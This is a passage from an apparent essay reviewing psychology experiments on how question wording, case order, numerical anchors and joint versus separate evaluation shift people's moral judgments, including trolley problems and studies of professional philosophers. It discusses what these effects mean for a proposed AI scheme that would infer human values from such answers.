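A question-writer also has to choose the word in which people give their verdict. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 people 15 short cases, including trolley problems, lies, a lost wallet and consensual incest. Each person rated every act with the same word, on a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 9 (unacceptable). The averages were close:

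| Word in the question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 |

O'Hara and colleagues put "morally" in front of the word for half the participants, which made the ratings slightly more lenient overall. Most of that change came from two cases about disgusting eating habits, where the average fell from 4.09 to 3.37. Perhaps "morally" reminded people that they could find something revolting without thinking it immoral. The researchers found no effect in the cases about lies, the lost wallet and moral luck (whether a driver happens to hit a pedestrian).

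They concluded that researchers can compare studies that use different words, because the effects were small and, for the disgusting and victimless acts, did not move the average rating across the midpoint of the scale. They made an exception for blame. When people judged the ordinary trolley case first and the question used the word "blameworthy", they rated pushing a man off a footbridge about the same as diverting the trolley. Studies usually find a difference between these two cases easily, and it returned when the question used "morally blameworthy" instead.

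Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, were less willing to treat the words as synonyms because they suspected that people hear "permissible" partly as a question about the law. Their 660 participants judged a small wrong done to prevent a larger harm, in three versions: the act was legal, it carried four years in prison, or the law was not mentioned. Each person answered in six terms. People judged the act more harshly in all six when it was illegal than when it was legal, by about a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was nearly twice as strong for "impermissible" as for "wrong".

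People were also harsher when asked whether the agent *should* do the act, or whether it was the *best* action. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that such questions make people anxious to avoid seeming cold and calculating. A simpler explanation is that an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do, so people can consistently call it permissible and still deny that the agent should do it. The evidence for any general difference between the terms is fragile, because the choice of term no longer improved the model's fit when the researchers analysed their results by dilemma instead of by participant.

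Much of this variation arises because the words mean different things. A person can consistently think that adultery is wrong but should not be forbidden. If a question-writer asks what is "forbidden" but records the answers as judgments about what is wrong, the results will slightly understate how much people disapprove and will mix in their beliefs about the law.

### What a choice of words can tell the listener

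Differences in meaning might explain part of the disease problem as well. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued in 2003 that a speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions carries information, and Shlomi Sher and McKenzie developed this idea in 2006 as "information leakage". Kühberger explains that speakers tend to describe things by whichever quantity is higher than they expected. Someone who calls a glass half full probably expected it to be emptier. In the same way, "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is a good result, and perhaps that the speaker recommends the programme, while "400 people will die" suggests the opposite, so it isn't irrational for a listener to respond to the difference.

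Kühberger thinks considerations like these undermine the usual conclusion that framing effects show people are irrational. In an experiment, however, any hint the wording gives about the speaker's opinion is false, because the researchers assign the wordings at random, though they seldom tell participants so. If this leakage of apparent opinion is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear when participants know the wording was chosen at random.

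This account may show that the respondents were rational, but it does not clearly show that their answers are evidence of their values. A person who chooses the certain programme because the question seemed to recommend it has sensibly reported someone else's opinion, which Armstrong's scheme would record as the respondent's own preference.

The psychologist David Mandel proposed a more specific difference in meaning. People often use a number as a minimum, as when someone who has three children truthfully says that she has two. A reader may therefore take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the first programme saves 200 or more and the second saves 200 or fewer, so it makes sense to prefer the first. In one of Mandel's experiments, most people read the numbers this way, and only they showed the usual framing effect.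 But people who read the numbers as exact may differ in other ways, so a better test is to change the text.

Mandel did this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme under "saved" and 26% under "die". With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, which halved the gap. But each group had only about 38 people, so a reduction of that size could easily be chance. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong effect even with precise numbers. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In the two most recent years, 63% of the students chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Some people probably do read the numbers as "at least", but that reading cannot account for most of the effect.

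### Describing both halves of the outcome

In the standard problem, the description of the certain programme gives either the 200 people who will be saved or the 400 who will not, while the description of the risky programme always gives both possible results. Writing "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" removes this imbalance. Several small studies found that the framing effect then vanishes.

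DeKay tested this more thoroughly by varying which half of each option people read about. Participants faced four choices, which concerned a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire that threatened animals. These are some of the results, with the numbers from the disease problem as illustration:

| What the question mentioned | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
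|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 24% | 48% |
| Both halves of both options | 25% | 35% |
| Gain: "200 saved" or "⅔ chance that none are saved". Loss: "400 die" or "⅓ chance that none die" | 11% | 82% |
| Gain: "400 not saved" or "⅓ chance that 600 are saved". Loss: "200 do not die" or "⅔ chance that 600 die" | 62% | 21% |

The gap fell from about 24 points to 10 when the descriptions were complete. DeKay assigned extra participants to this comparison, 477 in all, and the remaining gap was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios. The earlier studies may have been too small to detect it.

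The last two rows show how much leaving things out of a question can change people's answers. DeKay moved support for the gamble from 11% to 62% by changing only which half of each outcome the question mentioned. Both versions described gains using the verb "saved", neither stated anything false, and anyone could have worked out the missing half. The shift was larger than the famous one between "saved" and "die" in the same experiment.

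Prospect theory has trouble explaining these results because it does not specify how people treat a phrase like "400 people will not be saved". Fuzzy-trace theory explains them better by proposing that people reduce the numbers to a gist. The gain version becomes a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some will be saved or none will", so saving some for certain looks better. The loss version becomes a choice between "some people will die" and "some will die or none will", so the gamble looks better. This explains why deleting parts of the options has such large effects, but the theory predicts no effect when the descriptions are complete.

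DeKay found that a third account fitted better. In this account, people score each option by how good or bad its description sounds, with +1 for "200 saved" and −1 for "400 die". The phrase "400 not saved" is also negative but sounds milder, and its estimated score is −0.23. A complete description in gain terms then averages (1 − 0.23) / 2, or about +0.39. In loss terms, "200 do not die and 400 die" averages about −0.39. The gamble scores 0 both times, so people should still prefer the certain option in gain terms and the gamble in loss terms, with each preference 39% as strong as in the standard problem. This is close to what DeKay observed, although DeKay had not planned this version in advance and estimated the −0.23 from the same choices. The model also fitted data from an earlier experiment well.

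Complete descriptions do not rule out information leakage either. Even when a question states every number, its writer must still choose whether to say the other 400 people "die" or are "not saved", and a reader can take a hint from that choice.

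## How earlier questions change later answers

Psychologists have mostly studied the effect of question order with two trolley cases, Switch and Push. In Switch, a bystander diverts the trolley from five people towards one. In Push, the bystander saves the five by pushing a man off a footbridge to his death. Each participant judges both cases, with half starting with Switch and half with Push.

Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello ran this experiment in 2008. Diverting the trolley was acceptable to 94% of the people who saw Switch first, but to only 78% of those who had just judged Push. Opinions of Push hardly changed: 46% found it acceptable when it came first, and 48% when it came second. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (2011), Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel noticed the same asymmetry in several earlier experiments, some of which had produced it by accident. For example, they reanalysed data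 from Petrinovich and O'Neill and found that agreement with diverting the trolley, on a scale from −5 to +5, averaged 2.9 when that case came first and 1.5 when it followed two cases about killing a healthy person to save five patients.

### From Push to Switch in small steps

Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that people carry a judgment over from one case to the next more readily when the cases are alike. They put three intermediate cases, Trap, Redirect and Run Over, between Push and Switch, so that each case differed only a little from its neighbours. In all five, a railway employee could save three workers from a runaway train by an act that would kill a stranger. Fifty people at the University of Göttingen rated whether he should do it, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely). Half went from Switch to Push and half went the other way. Another 100 students had each judged just one case,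 which shows how people answer without any earlier question.

| Case | Judged alone | Switch-to-Push order | Push-to-Switch order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

People who started with Switch gave about the same ratings as people who saw only one case. Starting with Push lowered the ratings of all the other cases by more than a point, and the share who thought Karl should not divert the train rose from 32% to 68%.

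Individual answers show that this happened because people were more likely to carry over a "no" to later cases than a "yes". Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 still said no when they reached Switch. In the other group, 11 of the 17 people who began by approving of Switch had changed to no by the time they reached Push.

Nobody in this experiment judged Switch straight after Push, so it can't show that the small steps made the effect stronger. A later experiment in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) suggests that they did. It presented the two cases back to back to an online sample in the United Kingdom, and the average rating of Switch fell from 4.40 to 3.51. This drop of 0.89 was smaller than the 1.40 drop in Göttingen, though the difference might come from the people who took part.

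### Are philosophers immune?

Philosophers use cases like these as evidence for and against moral theories. When experiments began to show that irrelevant details affect people's answers, many philosophers replied with what became known as the expertise defence. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe it as the claim that philosophers are experts in their field, as lawyers and mathematicians are in theirs, so experiments on untrained people are weak evidence about philosophers. According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), the defence has to show that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, observes that an argument from analogy with other experts does not have to name any particular skill, such as resistance to bias.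 Experiments can still test whether philosophers have that resistance.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested it on professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. They used three types of paired cases:

- trolley cases such as Switch and Push
- moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl
- action and omission, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer one

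They counted how many people gave both members of a pair the same rating on a seven-point scale. These are the results for Switch and Push:

| Group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |

When Push came first, more people rated Switch as badly as Push. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, and the other types of case gave similar results.

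After reading every case, participants judged a general principle, the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, but only 46% of those who saw Push first did. When the order of the moral luck cases influenced answers in the same direction as the order of the trolley cases, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. For ethicists with PhDs it was 62% against 29%. Schwitzgebel concluded that some philosophers were choosing principles to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had already influenced.

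### Delay, familiarity and expertise

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether the philosophers had answered too quickly or did not know these cases well. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch and one other case. Half were given Push, and the rest were given Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops the victim into the trolley's path. Half the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

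The ratings below run from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad) and combine all participants.

| Case | Rating when first | Rating when second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

In this larger sample, people did judge Push slightly less harshly when it came after Switch. The effect of order on Switch was still more than three times as large.

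Neither philosophical training nor the enforced delay reduced these effects, although people in the delay group took about twice as long to answer. The sample was large enough to detect even a small reduction. The effects were no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who knew the trolley problem, the 20% who claimed expertise on it, or the 40% who said they already had a stable opinion. Among ethics specialists, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The larger shift among ethics specialists could be due to chance.

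Order also mattered in two problems modelled on the disease problem, one using the "saved" wording and the other the "die" wording. Whichever problem came second, people's answers to it were closer to the answers others gave to a first problem with the opposite wording.

The effect on general principles did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that they had changed the questionnaire, and that only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without knowing about such research. The choice of cases still had some influence, since 60% of non-philosophers endorsed double effect if they had judged Push and 50% if they had judged Drop, even though the doctrine treats these two cases alike. So the evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases is much stronger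 than the evidence that it changes people's principles. This is mildly encouraging for a scheme like Armstrong's, which relies on people's views about their own values to resolve their conflicting answers.

The philosopher Regina Rini found it puzzling that experts showed any effect. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to rescue a drowning child but give nothing to the distant poor, he could recall his answer, because he has written about the question for decades. Philosophers who know the trolley problem ought to be able to recall their view in the same way. Rini suggests that many of them have no settled view to recall, which would do little harm as long as they don't build theories on their reactions. The philosophers who claimed stable opinions in 2015 seem to count against this, but Rini doubts that such claims mean much, because it is unflattering to call one's own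 professional opinions "unstable". Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect the effects to disappear at some very high level of expertise. They doubt, for instance, that order would sway Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem.

Later results on other irrelevant influences are more mixed. Horvath and Wiegmann tested five of them on moral philosophers and laypeople, always presenting the cases in the same order. Overall, the influences affected both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But in a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers to one fisherman, only the laypeople's answers depended reliably on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the one being killed. This advantage for philosophers is uncertain, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number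 of effects tested. Horvath and Wiegmann also found no sign that judgments depend on whether the person judging is the one who acts, an effect that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich had reported in philosophers. They conclude that any defence of expertise would have to address each influence separately, since nobody can predict without experiments which ones philosophers resist.

### Why Push changes Switch more than Switch changes Push

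Many researchers explain order effects by a wish to be consistent, but this accounts for only one direction of the effect. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to kill one person to save five may feel bound to say the same about Switch. By the same reasoning, people who have approved of Switch should feel bound to approve of Push. Instead, as Schwitzgebel puts it, they "dig in their heels" about Push.

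The explanation therefore needs to account for why answers to Push are harder to change. Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives usually has a reason in mind, but nobody looks for a reason to let the child breathe. Someone who rejects Push may therefore settle on a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply it to every later case, while someone who approves of Switch may not have formed any rule. Lanteri and colleagues favoured another possibility, that Push causes a strong emotional reaction that later reasoning can't easily change. Wiegmann and colleagues' data could not distinguish between these explanations.

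Wiegmann and Waldmann propose that the asymmetry comes from the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, diverting the train saves the people on the main track and, separately, kills the person on the side track. If the train stopped just after the junction, the people on the main track would still live and nobody would die. A reader can therefore picture the action mainly as saving or mainly as killing. In Push, the man's death is part of the rescue because his body stops the train, so a reader can't picture the rescue without also picturing the killing.

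On this account, people who judge Push first are thinking about how an action leads to a death. They can find the same path in Switch, so they see Switch as a killing. People who judge Switch first are thinking about how an action leads to a rescue, but in Push that path runs through the death, so they can't find it on its own. Judgments should carry over only if the second case contains the same path on its own and people normally judge the two cases differently.

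Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with several other pairs of cases:

- In a reversed version of Push, a bystander pushes three people off the track, and the train goes on to kill someone further along. People approved of this action and disapproved of Push, but neither case affected the other. A general wish to be consistent would have drawn the answers together.
- Cases about a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes gave the same asymmetry as the trolley cases. Approval of the cases built like Switch fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when they came second, while the cases built like Push stayed at about 2.6. This happened even when the two cases came from different stories.
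- Raising the number of people saved from three to 1,000 brought Push close to the middle of the scale and moved Switch towards the top. If answers in the middle are simply easier to change, Push should now have been the one to move. Switch still moved and Push did not.

These results are hard to explain without something like the causal account, but a finding about Drop is hard to reconcile with it. Under that account, judging Switch first should not change how people judge Drop, because the victim in Drop is a means of stopping the trolley, as in Push. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that judging Switch first made people more lenient towards Drop, with a d of 0.31. Wiegmann and Waldmann used much smaller samples, so they could have missed a shift of that size in some of their comparisons.

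### When answers move apart

Some order effects push answers further apart. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, decided pairs of life-and-death cases. In the first study, which resembled the trolley experiments, participants acted as a judge deciding whether a hospital could allow a patient to die by suicide on its premises so that his organs could save two people. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% allowed it if they saw this case first, but only 39% did if they had already considered a patient with depression. Most people refused the patient with depression in either order.

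The next study used a shipwreck in which starving sailors killed and ate a crewmate. In one version, they drew lots, and the captain lost and accepted his fate. In the other, the captain and the mate killed the sleeping apprentice. Participants rated how reasonable it was for the killers to argue in court that circumstances had forced them to act. They judged the apprentice case more harshly after reading the more sympathetic captain case, giving it an average rating of 36.2 out of 100, compared with 51.5 when it came first.

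A wish to give consistent answers can't explain this. The captain case might instead draw attention to a fairer way of choosing the victim. A third study tested that idea by having a prosecutor tell participants that the sailors could have drawn lots. Among participants who judged the apprentice case alone, 71% convicted. The rate was 92% among those who had judged the captain case first, but only 75% among those who heard the prosecutor's remark, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. Judging a vivid case may therefore affect later answers in a way that hearing its lesson stated doesn't.

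Another possible mechanism is a running adjustment of opinion. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, describes how people combine evidence that arrives piece by piece. In a simple version, each new item moves a person's opinion part of the way from where it was towards the value of the item:

new opinion = old opinion + w × (value of the new item − old opinion)

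Here w is the weight of the new item. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's experiment, people rated Switch 4.40 and Push about 2.40 when they saw that case first. If w is 0.75, Switch should fall to 3.90 after Push, and Push should rise to 2.90 after Switch. These predicted changes are equal, but the actual ratings were 3.51 for Switch and 2.45 for Push. To match them, w would have to be about 0.55 for Switch and 0.98 for Push. The model can give negative items more weight than positive ones, but it doesn't explain why Push should get so much more.

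It also suits a different kind of task. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, for example, describes physicians whose diagnoses depended on whether they saw laboratory results or physical examination findings first. Both are evidence about one patient, whereas Switch and Push are separate cases, and the right answer to one might not help in answering the other.

### A test from quantum theory

The psychologists Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer use the mathematics of quantum theory to model how question order affects answers. They borrow the idea that measuring something can change it, so answering one question changes a person's state of mind before the next. They do not claim that the brain works by quantum physics. Their standard example is an American opinion poll about the honesty of Bill Clinton and Al Gore, in which the answers depended on which man the pollsters asked about first.

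The model represents a state of mind as an arrow of length 1. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's axis. Once the person answers, the arrow moves to the axis of the answer given, and the probabilities for the next question are calculated from that position.

Write p(AyBn) for the probability that someone who hears question A and then question B says yes to A and no to B. The model implies that

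p(AyBn) + p(AnBy) = p(ByAn) + p(BnAy)

The share of people who answer the two questions differently must be the same in both orders. Suppose the arrow is 30° from the "yes" axis of A and 60° from the "yes" axis of B, and the two axes are 30° apart. Someone who hears A first says yes to A with probability cos² 30°, or 75%. Someone who hears B first says yes to B with probability cos² 60°, or 25%. In either order, the second answer matches the first with probability 75%, so 25% of people answer the two questions differently.

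| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 56.25% | 18.75% |
| Yes to A, no to B | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| No to A, yes to B | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| No to both | 18.75% | 56.25% |

The two middle rows add up to 25% in each order, as the equality requires. Order still has a large effect on both questions. When each is asked second instead of first, approval of A falls from 75% to 37.5% and approval of B rises from 25% to 62.5%. In the model, the equality holds whatever the angles are, so if survey data violated it, researchers couldn't make the model fit by adjusting the angles. Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys in the United States and found that it held closely.

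The share of people who answer Switch and Push differently seems to depend on which case comes first. Hardly anyone approves of pushing the man but disapproves of diverting the trolley, so this share is roughly the approval of Switch minus the approval of Push. For it to stay the same, any fall in approval of Switch would have to be matched by an equal fall in approval of Push. In Lanteri and colleagues' experiment, the difference was 46 points (94 − 48) with Switch first and 32 points (78 − 46) with Push first.

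In the Göttingen experiment, 11 of 25 people (44%) answered the two cases differently when they started with Switch, compared with 3 of 25 (12%) when they started with Push. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. This is an imperfect test because the rule is about two consecutive questions and three other cases came between these two, but the results of both experiments depart from the equality in the same direction.

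The quantum model therefore describes many opinion polls well but doesn't explain the best-known order effect in moral psychology. It also doesn't explain why one case influences another, since researchers choose the angles to fit the answers. And it assumes that people learn nothing between their two answers except by answering. A question about Al Gore's honesty gives people little new information, but a story about pushing a man off a bridge may remind them of a reason they had overlooked.

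### Learning from an earlier case

If an earlier case brings a good reason to mind, it is sensible to change the next answer. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, use this point against philosophers who call moral intuitions unreliable because order affects them. They distinguish updating effects, which appear in the answers people give as they go through the cases, from true ordering effects, which remain after people have seen all the cases. Updating effects are common but may reflect ordinary learning. The evidence for true ordering effects is much weaker. Horne and Livengood add that order also affects memory, testimony, perception and careful reasoning, so a rule that rejected every judgment sensitive to order would leave very few judgments.

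The asymmetry between Switch and Push is compatible with the learning account. Answering Push first may remind people that the one victim has a claim not to be killed, which is easy to overlook in Switch. People who answer Switch first may learn nothing new about Push, where both the rescue and the killing are already obvious.

The results for philosophers are harder to explain as learning. Most of them knew the trolley problem before the experiment, and many had presumably taught it, so they can't have learned much from a few sentences about a footbridge. Order still affected them as much as other academics. Even if Push reminds experts of something, an expert who needs the reminder each time hardly has a settled view. The shipwreck studies also count against the learning account, because telling people the apparent lesson of the captain case had little effect on their verdicts.

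Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about double effect after all the cases, so their questions could detect a true ordering effect. They found one in 2012 but not in 2015. A more direct test would ask people who started with Switch to judge it again after Push. If they learned something from Push, they should lower their rating to about the Push-first group's rating. If they kept their first answer, two groups with the same information would still disagree. The Göttingen experiment could not test this because its software prevented people from changing earlier ratings.

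Whether considering Push first distorts or improves people's judgment of Switch matters for Armstrong's rule that only the first question in a period should count, because the rule would record their judgment of Switch before Push could affect it.

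## How numbers, comparison cases and answer formats change answers

Counting only a person's first answer removes the influence of earlier questions, but the contents of the question can still affect the answer. Many questions contain a number, and in some experiments an irrelevant number influenced both the first answer and later ones.

### A price from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two bottles of wine and a box of chocolates. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. Some of them would have to buy a product based on these answers, so they had a reason to answer carefully.

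The fifth of the class with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. For every product, students with above-median digits offered at least 57% more than the rest. Yet more than 95% priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The students seemed to know which of two products they valued more without knowing how much they valued either.

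Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. Because $25 is within her range for the ordinary wine, she could answer either way when asked if she would pay it. If she says yes, then to be consistent she must value the ordinary wine at $25 or more and the better wine more highly still. If she had said no, she could have given lower prices that were just as consistent.

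Wine has a market price that people may try to guess, so the researchers also used something that has none, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. They played it to 132 people, mostly students, and asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents or for 50 cents. A third group heard no number. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. People who had heard the higher number asked for 60 cents on average, and people who had heard the lower number asked for 40. In all groups, longer noises cost more, and the ratios between the prices were about the same. A simple formula describes this pattern:

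price = a × r(length)

Here *r* is the relative badness of a noise of a given length, and *a* sets the general level of the prices. Across all participants, the average prices were 28, 49 and 66 cents for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. If *r* is 1 for the 10-second noise, it is about 1.7 for 30 seconds and 2.3 for 60 seconds. The arbitrary number changed *a* but not *r*.

Consistent answers therefore do not show that a stable value lies behind them. Checking a person's prices against one another can test r but not a, because multiplying every price by the same amount leaves the comparisons unchanged. Moral trade-offs could have the same problem. Someone who has just considered whether 100 broken legs would be worse than one death might settle on a lower exchange rate than someone who has considered 10,000, and still give consistent answers about broken arms and lost fingers.

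Practice didn't remove the effect, which lasted through nine rounds of pricing, and auctions didn't remove it either. Bids in each auction converged, but around the number that group had heard. In another experiment, people heard three different noises, each paired with a number. One group heard 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other heard the reverse. For the third noise, the first group still asked for less (45 cents against 63), although its latest number was 90 cents and the other group's was 10. The first number therefore had more influence than the latest one.

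These results pose a difficulty for Armstrong's scheme. If Ariely and colleagues are right, people's answers are most arbitrary when no earlier decision constrains them, and one-step hypotheticals concern new issues on which people have made no earlier decisions. Armstrong's AI would average people's answers over many phrasings, but the average would still depend on the numbers in those phrasings.

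The number people had seen earlier changed the price they put on the noise, but it made no detectable difference to how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The effect also appeared in a further experiment that didn't involve money, in which people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds to avoid the drink, and those who had considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports cases in which people who had sampled an experience still had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad.

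### Replications

Later experiments have found effects ranging from none to strong. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the product experiment with students in Los Angeles, using random numbers from a computer instead of social security digits. The correlations between number and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 in the original, but from −0.11 to 0.21 in their first experiment, and were all close to zero in their second. The researchers also found no effect on the prices people put on gambles.

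Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The higher number raised prices by 29%, compared with 50% in the original. The standardised effect was 0.26, compared with about 0.94, and could have been due to chance. The original data are lost, which makes a closer comparison difficult. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the new experiment was too imprecise to count against the old one. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall, and a person whose price rose from 3 cents to 6 might round both to 5.

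This objection seems right about the noise experiment, but it doesn't explain the results from Los Angeles. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to explain them by varying how they recruited people, what they told them about the purpose of the task and where the numbers came from. The effect appeared throughout, and none of these changes made a clear difference to it. Across their own experiments and three earlier ones, the average correlation was 0.27 (equivalent to a d of roughly 0.56). That is weaker than in the original study but similar to the published effect of wording on moral answers. Each extra dollar in the arbitrary number added about 23 cents to the price. At that rate, a question-writer whose questions mentioned $60 on average would record prices about $9 higher than one whose questions mentioned $20.

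*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the largest pooled analysis, covers numerical judgments of every kind, including estimates of facts. Answers given after a high number differed from those given after a low number by 0.83 on a measure close to Cohen's d, and the effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias. It was smaller or absent when the number was random or when people had money at stake.

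The weaker effect of random numbers suggests that people may partly be treating numbers as hints. Yoon and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants said they had thought their social security digits were informative. In their own experiments, however, random numbers influenced answers about as much as social security digits did, so hints may not be the whole explanation. The numbers in a moral questionnaire are rarely random, so respondents have more reason to treat them as hints. If they do, their answers partly reflect what they think the question-writer believes, as with the choice between "saved" and "die".

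### Damages, seabirds and lives

The best evidence about how anchors affect judgments of moral quantities comes from law. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments on legal decisions and concluded that salient numbers affect both damages and prison terms. They suggest that lawmakers could use knowledge of these effects to limit unwanted anchors, and that lawyers could use it to decide how much to demand. A demand is not an arbitrary number, though, because a juror may reasonably take a large one as evidence of a serious injury.

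Yoon and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Green and colleagues asked people whether they would pay a given amount to save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. People who saw a higher amount then said they would pay more, but the payments were hypothetical. Field experiments with real payments have found weak effects or none, so the seabird result may exaggerate how much a suggested amount changes what people actually give.

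People's answers about public causes also change surprisingly little with numbers that ought to matter. Ariely and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. Answers change least when each person sees only one version. In a study of groceries, the gap between the prices people gave for a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as big when the same people priced both as when each person priced only one.

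There is little direct evidence on anchoring in moral hypotheticals, such as whether an irrelevant number would change how many lives people think would justify a killing. Damages, prison terms and donations all call for a number, but most trolley cases call for a verdict or a rating, and anchoring might not affect verdicts. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports that anchoring vanished in two studies where people answered on a visual scale or picked one of two options. It would be a mistake to use the 0.83 for numerical judgments in general as an estimate for moral ones.

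### One case or two

The lake and grocery results depended on whether people saw one quantity or two. Psychologists call these conditions separate evaluation (judging an option alone) and joint evaluation (judging it beside another), and the two can produce opposite rankings. One study that Ariely and colleagues describe used two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. When each person saw only one candidate, the first was rated more favourably, but people who saw both preferred the second. The usual explanation is that people can't easily tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot until they see another figure, while a conviction looks bad without any comparison.

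Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, looked for the same pattern in judgments about killing, in six studies with 719 people in total. A conference poster on the research, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives detailed figures, though it numbers the studies differently. Participants read pairs of cases. In one case of each pair, a person kills someone indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saves five others. In the other, a person kills someone directly and with gruesome violence, and saves 100. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more morally right:

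| Case | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect killing that saves 5 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| Direct killing that saves 100 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

People who saw one type of case rated the indirect killing as clearly better. People who saw both rated the direct killing as slightly better, and Landy and colleagues found the same reversal when the same participants judged the cases in both ways. The disappearance of a 1.19 gap is a substantial change, but the two ratings in the last column are almost equal, so people who saw both cases did not, on average, clearly favor the direct killing.

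Most of the change came from the indirect killing, whose rating fell by 0.82, while the other case's rating rose by 0.46. Saving five people apparently looks less impressive beside saving 100. The indirect killing's rating might have risen if it had been paired with a killing that saved only two.

Judging cases together can also make people more consistent without making them agree. Most people's separate verdicts on Switch and Push fit the doctrine of double effect, but when Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) had participants consider both cases together, the participants tended to drop that principle. Some approved of acting in both cases because it saves more lives, and others rejected acting in either because they thought it wrong to take an action that kills.

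Either answer is consistent, so we can't use consistency to decide which one expresses a person's values. It's also unclear whether dropping the principle was an improvement. People may have realized from the comparison that they had no good reason to treat the cases differently, or the matching death tolls may have distracted them from a reason they would normally accept.

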